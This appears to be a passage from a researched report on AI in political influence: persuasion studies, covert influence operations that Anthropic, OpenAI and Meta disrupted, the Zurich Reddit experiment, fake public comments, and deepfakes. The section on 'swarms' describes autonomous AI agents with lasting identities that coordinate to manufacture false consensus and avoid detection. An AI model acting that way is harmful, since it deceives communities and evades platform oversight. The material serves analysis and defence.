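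Matz and Teeny have a different explanation. As *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarises it, tailoring to a characteristic shouldn't help if the characteristic isn't psychologically important to the person. Someone's age or postcode may have little to do with why they support sanctions on China, whereas an extravert may want a livelier holiday. This is plausible, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their experiment doesn't show that AI personalisation can't work. But the ten facts in their experiment included party, ideology and religion, which many people care deeply about, and tailoring to those worked no better than tailoring to the others.

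The subject of the message may explain more. People can have quite different reasons to spend a weekend in Rome, such as nightlife or ancient ruins, but a policy may have one or two strong arguments that work on nearly everyone. In the earlier example, holidays belong in the top row and many policies in the bottom one.

Tailoring doesn't seem to become more effective in conversation, probably because a chatbot can already respond to what a person says. The conspiracy-theory chatbots answered each believer's own reasons, which are a better guide than age or gender to what might change someone's mind. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also distinguishes adapting a chatbot's manner to someone's personality from adapting its arguments to their values and circumstances. Researchers will keep getting conflicting results if they treat all of these as a single thing called "personalisation".

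Tailoring political messages with basic personal facts probably adds a fraction of a point to their effect, and wrong facts can weaken them considerably. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, wrongly tailored arguments had about half the effect of generic ones. A campaign with patchy or outdated data could easily lose more from its mistakes than it gains from its correct guesses. The estimate could still change, because better models might tailor messages more effectively and, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, most research so far has used generic messages.

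### A targeting platform in Malaysia

Customers have sought targeting tools without waiting for evidence that they work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed an account used to build and run a commercial election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. Investigators linked the account to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to the platform. The platform was presented as a tool for countering disinformation, but the operators advertised it in their own documents as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

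The operators used census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. They focused on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive political subjects. The platform also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and an invented news site. Its operators produced dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some of their requests in whole or in part, including after it had identified one dossier as political defamation.

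Anthropic found no evidence that the operation reached real communities, and so rated it Category Two on the Breakout Scale. The quality of its targeting is therefore untested. Profiling a constituency is also much easier than reaching it, because public posts on X aren't limited to the voters of one district. Anthropic doesn't report that people in different constituencies saw different messages.

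The operators would also have struggled to learn which messages worked. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that online sellers can see who bought something and use that to improve their targeting, while political campaigns rarely get reliable information about attitudes or votes. The likes and views on the Malaysian platform's dashboards came from its own fake accounts, so they didn't show what voters in any constituency found convincing.

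## Fake journalists, news sites and crowds

The Malaysian platform ran both a fake news site and about a thousand fake accounts. A fake news site makes a claim look independently checked, while fake accounts make an opinion look common. Both give the operator credibility that readers wouldn't give to a government or an advertising agency speaking in its own name. In another case, Anthropic linked a network of about 300 fake accounts to officials of the United Arab Emirates. An internal report called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset".

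### What readers infer

When a newspaper reports that a minister took a bribe, few readers can check the story. They trust it because they assume a journalist looked at the evidence and the paper would suffer if the story were false. Both assumptions are wrong for a front outlet. Its story might still be true, but readers are mistaken about who chose to publish it and why.

A story can mislead readers more when several seemingly independent outlets repeat it. Suppose each honest outlet is twice as likely to report a bribe if it happened as if it didn't. One report then doubles the odds that the bribe happened, and five independent reports multiply them by 2⁵, or 32. If a single operator writes all five, together they provide no more evidence than one report, and they provide none if the operator would have published them whether or not the bribe happened. Anthropic describes a former editor-in-chief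 of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, whose Claude-written stories ran in a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets, so that each seemed to confirm the others.

The same arithmetic applies to a crowd on questions of fact, such as whether the trams run late. But social proof also includes looking to a crowd to learn what others approve of and what is safe to say. A resident who supports the tram line may keep quiet if a thousand neighbours seem to oppose it, and whoever runs the fake crowd then benefits without changing her mind.

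Even a little fake support can attract real support. In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a social news site a single fake upvote. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it. However, the comments already had an active audience, and the experiment measured votes on comments rather than political opinions.

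### The work that AI took over

A fake newsroom needs articles, authors and often translators, and a fake crowd needs thousands of short posts that don't look copied from one another. Operators used to pay people to write all of this, but a language model can now write most of it.

Networks of fake accounts now routinely use generative AI. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers networks that the company removed from Facebook and Instagram for using false identities to mislead people. Meta found generative AI in every one. The networks' uses ranged from making a profile photo to automatically producing text, pictures and video, so the finding shows little about how much any network depended on it.

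*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the difference AI makes. It compares a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after the site adopted AI tools. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, though it may have expanded partly for other reasons. Survey participants found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

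Much of the work is more routine than writing propaganda. In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator also had Claude score staff articles and recommend which employees to keep. Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude for planning documents that would otherwise have required an office of staff. In Kenya, the operator had chosen the political messages before using a chatbot, and mainly wanted it to produce a lot of text that sounded natural.

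### Newsrooms without reporters

The French agency's network of about 70 websites and 8,913 articles is the clearest case of cheaply produced news. Anthropic found that it rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences and added a political angle to stories that had none. It also moved stories into unrelated countries without their original context. On September 11, 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes, each in a tone suited to its region.

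Anthropic says the network focused heavily on Congo, and that its articles about the country typically took the government's side. Most of the fake personas that followed the network on X in its first weeks were also tied to Congo. But Anthropic counted only 318 articles about the country, or about one in 28. The rest may have been paid work for other clients, or filler to make the sites look like real newsrooms. The articles linked to one another to raise the sites' position in search results, so a site with few readers could still reach people if search engines or chatbots passed its stories on.

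The Bangladeshi operation was much smaller, and one person ran it. A program requested Bengali stories in fixed batches and produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 descriptions for an image generator. The operator wanted to turn these into livestreams for rural supporters of the Awami League who couldn't read well, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic couldn't identify the channels that carried the full output. Since the intended viewers already supported the party, the operation could probably have done no more than strengthen their loyalty or increase turnout.

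### Getting into real outlets

An operator can avoid having to find readers by placing material in an outlet that already has them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations that did this.

The first used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors around the world. Its operators appeared to be in Iran and used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

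The invented journalists gained more credibility from some outlets than from others. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two outlets that carried their work. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later removed their author pages. The other outlet was the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without an editor reviewing the text first. A reader who arrives by a shared link may not realise this.

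Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. If he is right, AI helped the operation most by getting a few articles past editors. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

OpenAI's other case came from Russia and reached further than any operation the company had disrupted before. According to their own reports, the operators posed as a regional education authority in Lima in May 2026 and told Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians honour Bandera as an independence fighter, while many Poles remember that his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish report on it, a far-right Polish member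 of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale because a politician had taken up the story. The press reported on a real event, but readers didn't know that Russian operators had arranged it. AI seems to have played a modest part. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign material. They did produce some fake leaked documents and audio scripts, and a few of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

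The radio operation in the Central African Republic had the simplest route to an audience because its output aired daily on Radio Lengo Songo. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner says the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operators also got airtime on the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Local news sites and Telegram channels carried the operation's material too. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

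Listeners would have taken all of this for Central African journalism. The station had been broadcasting for years before anyone there could use Claude, so AI made its programmes cheaper to produce but didn't create its audience. Anthropic gives no listening figures, and daily broadcasts don't show how many people heard or believed them.

### Think tanks, pollsters and witnesses

The Russian group behind the Peruvian emails also ran the Social Research Center, which described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators hired, paid and directed local researchers under the invented name Mia Clark. OpenAI believes the researchers didn't know they were working for Russians. The center published more than 60 articles, many with original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

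It isn't obvious what the operators gained from accurate articles about the Indian diaspora. They may have wanted a respectable name to use later, or access to the experts the researchers interviewed. A Russian operation in 2020 had also posed as an independent news outlet. Fact-checking the articles wouldn't expose an organisation like this, because the deception is about who owns it.

*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which claims to be an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's site and found that 34 were copies. The site also published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

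The institute used people's names as well as their work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute's roster included at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Fortune (2026) found that the roster also included scholars who had died before the institute existed. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* (2026) reports that the associated Telegram channels have 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each, and places the operation at the low end of Category Three.

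A fake pollster can make a view seem backed by both experts and the public. Meta removed a Russian network that invented a research institute to survey Moldovans. The surveys asked leading and emotional questions, and the network advertised the answers as statistics. Some respondents may have been genuine, which makes the results harder to dismiss than posts from invented accounts, but the questions had largely determined the answers.

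Some fake sources target officials instead of the public. The operation that Anthropic linked to the UAE published human-rights reports under the copied identity of a real Swiss organisation. The operator also wrote testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with no mention of the UAE. Anthropic says in its summary that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but says in its account of the case that it can't confirm whether the material reached its intended audience. Reaching a few diplomats could be more useful to a government than a large online following, but would hardly register on the Breakout Scale.

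### Influence for hire

Many of these operators were probably working for someone else. The French agency supported different political sides in different countries, and Anthropic concluded that the agency was following its customers' wishes, though Anthropic couldn't identify any of them. The invented journalists also appeared to come from a commercial operator. Meta removed a commercial operation in Israel, and OpenAI linked some Chinese accounts to a private company that probably worked for provincial governments. Contractors let clients deny involvement, and they run covert influence campaigns for clients who couldn't do so themselves.

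Contractors can also cite the number of articles and posts as proof of their work, and AI makes it very easy to increase these numbers. Staff have the same incentive to exaggerate. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to help write reports in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Outsiders can also believe exaggerated claims about an operation's reach. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that looked like the work of a marketing company. OpenAI had based its earlier estimate of the operation's reach on the media partnerships the operation advertised, but later concluded that these were probably fictional.

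### Crowds that drew no crowd

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described Chinese accounts that posed as ordinary Americans and complained about data centres. They used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips arguing that demand from AI was raising household electricity bills, and posted them with links to real news reports. A second group criticised American tariffs, and fake accounts connected with it also spread a false story that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

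The electricity complaint drew on many Americans' worries about power prices and data centres, and the operators had started from a legitimate newspaper's reporting. A fake crowd is easier to disguise when many real people already hold the same view, but it also adds less, since those people would have held it anyway.

OpenAI has an interest here because it needs data centres. It calls the debate legitimate and says it has no evidence that the accounts shifted opinion. Less careful readers could use a report like this to dismiss local opponents as foreign bots. That would hurt the people the operators imitated, even though hardly anyone saw the fake posts.

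Meta's networks were mostly small too. One that targeted the EU and Ukraine had Facebook pages with about 1,300 followers. Another, aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election, had about 9,600 followers on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram. It used invented people such as "Ani", a 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan. Some of the followers in these counts may also be fake accounts. The Israeli operation automated comments tailored to the posts they appeared under, hoping the apparent interest would draw more real readers to its main pages.

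### Where the audiences came from

The operations with the largest output were not the ones that travelled furthest.

| Operation | Known output | Main route to the public | Breakout category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments on US data centres and tariffs | Batches of comments and cartoons | Fake accounts | One |
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and local influencers | One |
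| French agency's network | 8,913 articles | Its own sites and fake accounts | Two |
| Burke Institute | Copied research and an index | Its own site and Telegram channels | Three (low end) |
| Invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles | About a dozen existing outlets | Four |
| Central African radio | Daily broadcasts | An existing station and the national broadcaster | Four |
| Peruvian school events | Forged emails to schools | Peruvian and Polish press | Five |

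OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years and found that those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic found that content had the widest genuine reach where state media distributed it.

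A simple equation explains most of this:

total views = number of items × average views per item

AI increases the number of articles published, but the average number of readers per article depends on the outlet, which builds its audience slowly by giving people reasons to come back. A network that publishes a thousand articles with ten readers each gets no more views than one article with 10,000 readers, and the network's views may well come from the same few people. Readers also have limited time, so most extra output goes unread.

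The categories exaggerate the pattern, though. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media carry its content, so operations that get into the media score higher almost by definition. Comparing how many people saw each item would be a stronger test, but investigators rarely have that number. Very few of an outlet's 2 million followers may have read the planted article. OpenAI gave a Category Four rating to an earlier Chinese operation that had placed long anti-American articles in Latin American media, possibly by paying for them, but it couldn't measure engagement.

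Some cases are also more likely to be discovered than others. Press articles stay online under a name investigators can search for, while a convincing comment from a fake neighbour may never attract attention. Still, the French network published more than 8,000 articles and drew little visible response, which is hard to explain if volume alone brings readers.

Fake accounts might be more effective if they joined communities where people already talk and listen to each other. Researchers have tested this once on a large scale, without telling the people involved.

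### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments. One claimed to be a male rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

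According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, which earned them about 3% of the time. Comments tailored to the person, using traits a model had inferred from their past posts, earned deltas about 18% of the time, and untailored ones 17%, so tailoring again added little. A third version, trained on comments that had done well in the forum, earned deltas 9% of the time.

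These figures don't show that AI argues six times as well as people, because the researchers didn't assign posts at random to human and AI commenters. Human members choose when to reply and may write only one line, while the AI wrote a full argument each time. The forum also attracts people who are willing to reconsider. The experiment didn't compare invented identities with honest ones, so it doesn't show whether the fake trauma survivor persuaded anyone who would have resisted the same argument from someone who didn't claim that experience.

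It does show that AI accounts can take part in a real community for months and get members to say they have changed their minds. The draft reports that no member raised a suspicion that AI had written the comments. In this respect the accounts did much better than the crowds in the threat reports, probably because their readers on the forum had asked to hear the other side.

The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Many members were angry, especially about the invented trauma. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had consented to take part. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral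 and legal level".

The researchers said in their defence that they had reviewed each comment for harm before posting it, and that the experiment would have been unrealistic if people had known about it. Malicious operators won't ask for consent either, so covert tests may be the only way to find out what they could achieve. The moderators replied that other methods exist. OpenAI had tested persuasion on arguments taken from the same forum without posting anything there.

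The moderators have the stronger argument about the invented identities, because the researchers could have tested undisclosed AI arguments without posing as a rape survivor. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. As a result, the most realistic evidence on covert AI persuasion is a draft whose data other scientists can't examine.

### Comments to public bodies

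Someone has to read what a fake crowd submits to a public consultation, which isn't true of what it posts on social media. American federal agencies generally invite comments on a proposed rule and must respond to the significant points in them.

Operators were faking crowds like these before they could use language models. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about net neutrality were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for 8.5 million of the fake comments, all supporting repeal, and one college student submitted 7.7 million opposing it. Many of the fake comments used repeated or templated wording, which helped investigators find them.

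Language models remove that clue. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency which ones were his, so they didn't affect the decision.

Elected officials are also vulnerable to AI-written messages. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent roughly 32,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators, some written by students and the others by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The legislators' response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails than for the students'. Current models write far better than GPT-3.

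None of this shows that fake comments change policy. Agencies are supposed to weigh the substance of comments instead of counting them, and replying to a letter takes a legislator little effort. But an official may use the number of letters to judge what voters care about, and that estimate becomes useless if one person can write them all. Fake comments also take up staff time, which makes it easier to miss a real comment with a good point.

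### The argument about swarms

So far, people have had to run most fake crowds, even when AI wrote the posts. In 2026 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that this is about to change. They described "swarms" of AI agents, each with a lasting identity and a memory of past conversations, that pursue a shared goal with little supervision. The agents could join communities, vary what they say and adjust to how people respond.

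The argument has three main steps. Investigators often catch fake crowds because the accounts post similar text at similar times, and agents that write independently would leave fewer such traces. Agents could also learn from responses, so a crowd that began badly could improve. If the agents produced a convincing false consensus in many communities at once, members would lose the independent opinions that make a crowd worth listening to.

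Parts of this already exist. Anthropic found operations in which one set of standing instructions guided Claude through hundreds of sessions, and the Iranian exile group that impersonated an activist shared an agent with a lasting memory. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appears to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. AI CERTs, a training company, describes a University of Southern California simulation in which dozens of agents, told only to support a candidate, coordinated their messages without a script.

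The simulation shows that agents can coordinate, but its audience was also artificial, so it can't show that real people would follow the agents or change their minds. Meta, which can see accounts on its own platforms, reported in August 2026 that it had not yet found threat actors using autonomous agents extensively at scale. It also says its defences still work because they rely on how accounts behave and connect rather than on spotting AI-written text. Meta has an interest in that conclusion, though it adds that defenders will probably not keep their advantage indefinitely.

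Another constraint is that agents need accounts that platforms won't remove, and new accounts have no followers. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that someone had probably stockpiled for sale, so the supply is larger than one might expect, but Meta found them before most had been used. Learning is also a constraint, because a swarm that trained itself on likes from its own fake accounts, like those on the Malaysian platform's dashboards, wouldn't get better at influencing real people.

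Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that counts of known cases would miss a successful swarm, because it wouldn't appear in anyone's threat report. But if that excused every missing observation, the claim would be impossible to test. Swarms should leave some evidence outside the platforms, such as leaked company documents, invoices or AI developers' records, and GoLaxy's documents are an example of such evidence becoming public. So far, this evidence shows operators building tools, but not a swarm that has won over a large community.

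*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also distinguishes between production and effect. AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it remains unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion. The Reddit experiment is a reason not to find that uncertainty too reassuring. Its accounts didn't need a swarm or an audience of their own, because the forum's members assumed that they were talking to one another.

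## Fabricated images, voices and video

Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, voices and videos that pass for real recordings. They exploit people's trust in recordings, which seem to let them check an event for themselves. By contrast, the researchers could pose as trauma survivors on Reddit, but forum members had only their written claims to go on.

### Why recordings count as evidence

A camera records whatever happens in front of it, without the lies or memory errors that can distort a witness's account. In *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee described recordings as potentially powerful evidence of the truth and noted that fakes used to be relatively easy to detect.

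Cheap fakery makes even genuine videos weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a video of a minister taking a bribe would surface in 10% of cases where the minister took one and in 0.1% of cases where the minister didn't. The video then multiplies the odds of guilt by 100. If cheap fakery raises the second figure to 2%, the video multiplies the odds by only 5. Viewers who trust video as much as before are then easy to fool, but if they trust it less, they will also discount genuine videos, which helps a guilty minister.

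A deepfake can make people believe in an event that never happened. Because deepfakes exist, people can also come to doubt real events. A fake can damage someone's reputation even among people who know it is fake. Researchers have tested these effects separately, with quite different results.

### Telling synthetic from real

People are bad at spotting deepfakes. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies with about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, which was not significantly different from guessing. Many of those studies used fakes made with older software.

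People are now worse at spotting AI-generated faces than they would be if they guessed. Katie Gray and colleagues reported in 2025 that ordinary participants recognised only 31% of synthetic faces as synthetic, while "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional ability to remember faces, recognised 41%. Five minutes of training in common flaws, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, raised these figures to 51% and 64%. The training may not help for long, because newer image generators make fewer of these mistakes.

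Cloned voices, which software copies from recordings of a particular person, can sound almost as human as real ones. Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real voices and 41% of synthetic voices that didn't copy a particular person. An impersonator also needs the clone to sound like the right person. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real voice it copied for the same speaker about 80% of the time.

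In experiments with political speeches that Matthew Groh and colleagues published in 2024, people spotted fakes more accurately from video with sound than from a transcript, because they relied more on how a politician spoke than on what the politician said. That advantage may be shrinking. In 2026 Runway, which sells a video generator and benefits if people can't tell its clips from real ones, showed about 1,000 people a mix of real clips and clips from its own model. They classified 57% correctly.

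Participants in these tests knew that some of the material was fake and were looking for it, so people scrolling through a feed probably do worse. But the tests also removed context people normally use, such as who posted a clip and whether any news outlet has confirmed it. Context is least useful just after a shocking event. After the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, AI-generated pictures spread rapidly, partly because people saw them before verified information was available, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*.

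Surveys are a poor substitute for such tests. In a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey, more than half of Americans said they weren't confident they could detect AI-generated content, according to Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026). That measures confidence rather than ability, and people who have general doubts may still believe a convincing clip.

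### Whether a fake video persuades more than text

Failing to spot a fake video matters less if a written lie would have been just as convincing. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger compared the two by presenting Americans with invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed the scandal, and about as many believed the audio and text versions.

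In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared real political clips with written versions of the same material and found a small advantage for video. People were more likely to believe that something had happened if they saw it on video, but the video changed their political attitudes only slightly more than the text did.

If real video has only a slight advantage over text in changing attitudes, greater realism alone shouldn't give deepfakes a large one. Wittenberg's team used genuine footage, and no deepfake can look more real than that. Current deepfakes would probably still do better than the Warren videos, since both experiments predate today's video generators.

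### Damage that survives a warning

Even a modest change in attitudes can hurt the person in the video. Tom Dobber and colleagues made a deepfake of a Dutch Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion and showed it to some of their 278 participants. Those who saw it thought less of him, but not of his party. The researchers measured attitudes right after the video, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

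Warnings don't fully prevent this kind of harm. In three experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and told some of them beforehand that the video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including participants who said they believed the warning. The person in the video was a stranger, so participants had no other information to judge by. A warning might work better for a deepfake of a politician viewers already know a lot about.

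Sexual deepfakes can humiliate their subjects even if every viewer knows the pictures are fake. They usually depict women, children and public officials, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that general warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos and did not help them tell real videos from fake ones.

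### Calling a real recording fake

Guilty people can exploit public distrust of recordings by dismissing real evidence as fake. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". The same distrust can also harm honest people. After Gabon's government released a video of the country's president in apparent good health, an allegation that the video was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

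*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes the first experiments on whether dismissing a real scandal as fake works for politicians. The researchers ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The politician then either stayed silent or dismissed the story as fake, in a statement the researchers had written. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

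Two of the experiments compared text with video. The figures show how much each statement raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| How people learned of the scandal | "Nobody can tell what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
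| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

These gains are substantial for a single short statement. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read only about the scandal said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. Blaming opponents raised support even among the other party's supporters, though by less than among the politician's own.

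The one positive result for video is hard to interpret. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, so the excuse may have become more plausible. But the second experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different website. Schiff and colleagues also point out that the two excuses weren't equivalent, because a politician only had to deny a written report but had to claim that somebody had gone to the trouble of faking a video.

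Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a much larger effect for video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026). They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants who then read a claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

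This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Part of the gap may exist because confessing hurt the politician rather than because lying helped, and the experiment couldn't separate the two because it didn't test what happened when the politician stayed silent. In the researchers' analysis, changed beliefs about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gap. But most participants in the German experiment hadn't seen the footage before, whereas half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar, which might have made them harder to deny. The German experiment also took place in early 2024, before video generators became widely available, and the excuse has presumably become more believable since.

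It is less clear that deepfakes are the reason politicians gain support by calling true stories fake. Politicians denied true stories long before AI, and when Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial, the difference in support was small enough to be due to chance. Plain denials may also work better now that people expect fakes, but no one ran the same experiment before deepfakes existed. In another experiment, the team found that fact-checking can remove the gain in support.

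A single false claim didn't reduce Americans' trust in the media compared with silence, though it left trust slightly lower than an apology did. The German experiment found no clear difference in trust between the false claim and the apology. Such claims could still reduce trust if people heard them every week. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content.

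### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice, telling them to "save your vote" for the general election. A political operative later admitted commissioning the calls. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). State officials estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Biden won the primary comfortably as a write-in candidate, and nobody has shown that the calls stopped anyone from voting.

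Fakes circulated throughout the rest of the 2024 campaign. Atlantic Council's *The Big Story* (2024) lists images of Donald Trump being arrested, posing with Black supporters, and hugging Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Trump supporters disliked. None is known to have affected the result. In Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the US election had avoided a major AI incident but warned against concluding that the danger had passed. In the 2025 elections, someone posted an AI-generated image of false Utah results before the polls had closed, and the state's lieutenant governor warned voters about it. It is unknown how many people saw or believed the image.

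By the 2026 midterms, candidates were using deepfakes openly. A year earlier, Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) had described how platforms were normalizing AI video of public figures, which had once been off-limits. Many of the new advertisements looked realistic but showed cartoonish scenes. In Georgia, one candidate for governor showed his rival shovelling money into a furnace, and another showed his opponents fighting with padded sticks (Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026)). Few viewers would have taken these scenes for real events.

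Other fabrications are easier to mistake for the truth. Axios also reports that Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat in Texas, used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has "only seen a farm on Instagram". His campaign defended its new tactics as a way around what it called lopsided coverage in the established media (The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*).

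A disclaimer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Republican Senate campaign committee put a tiny "AI Generated" label on its deepfake of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas (The American Prospect, *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, 2026). A separate Russia-linked video also targeted Talarico in October (Council on Foreign Relations, *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*). By August 2026, 29 states had laws on election deepfakes in effect (Axios, *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*, 2026).

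No one has shown that any of these midterm fakes changed votes. Without a control group, it would be hard to separate a fake's effect from the effects of a campaign's many other advertisements. Ordinary campaign advertising barely changes how people vote in general elections, so a large effect from a single fake clip would be surprising. But if a fake discouraged a few hundred people from voting in a close local race, the effect would be easy to miss.

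### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how easily someone could get false election images from popular AI tools and whether chatbots would recognise these images. Its main study ran from February to August 2026.

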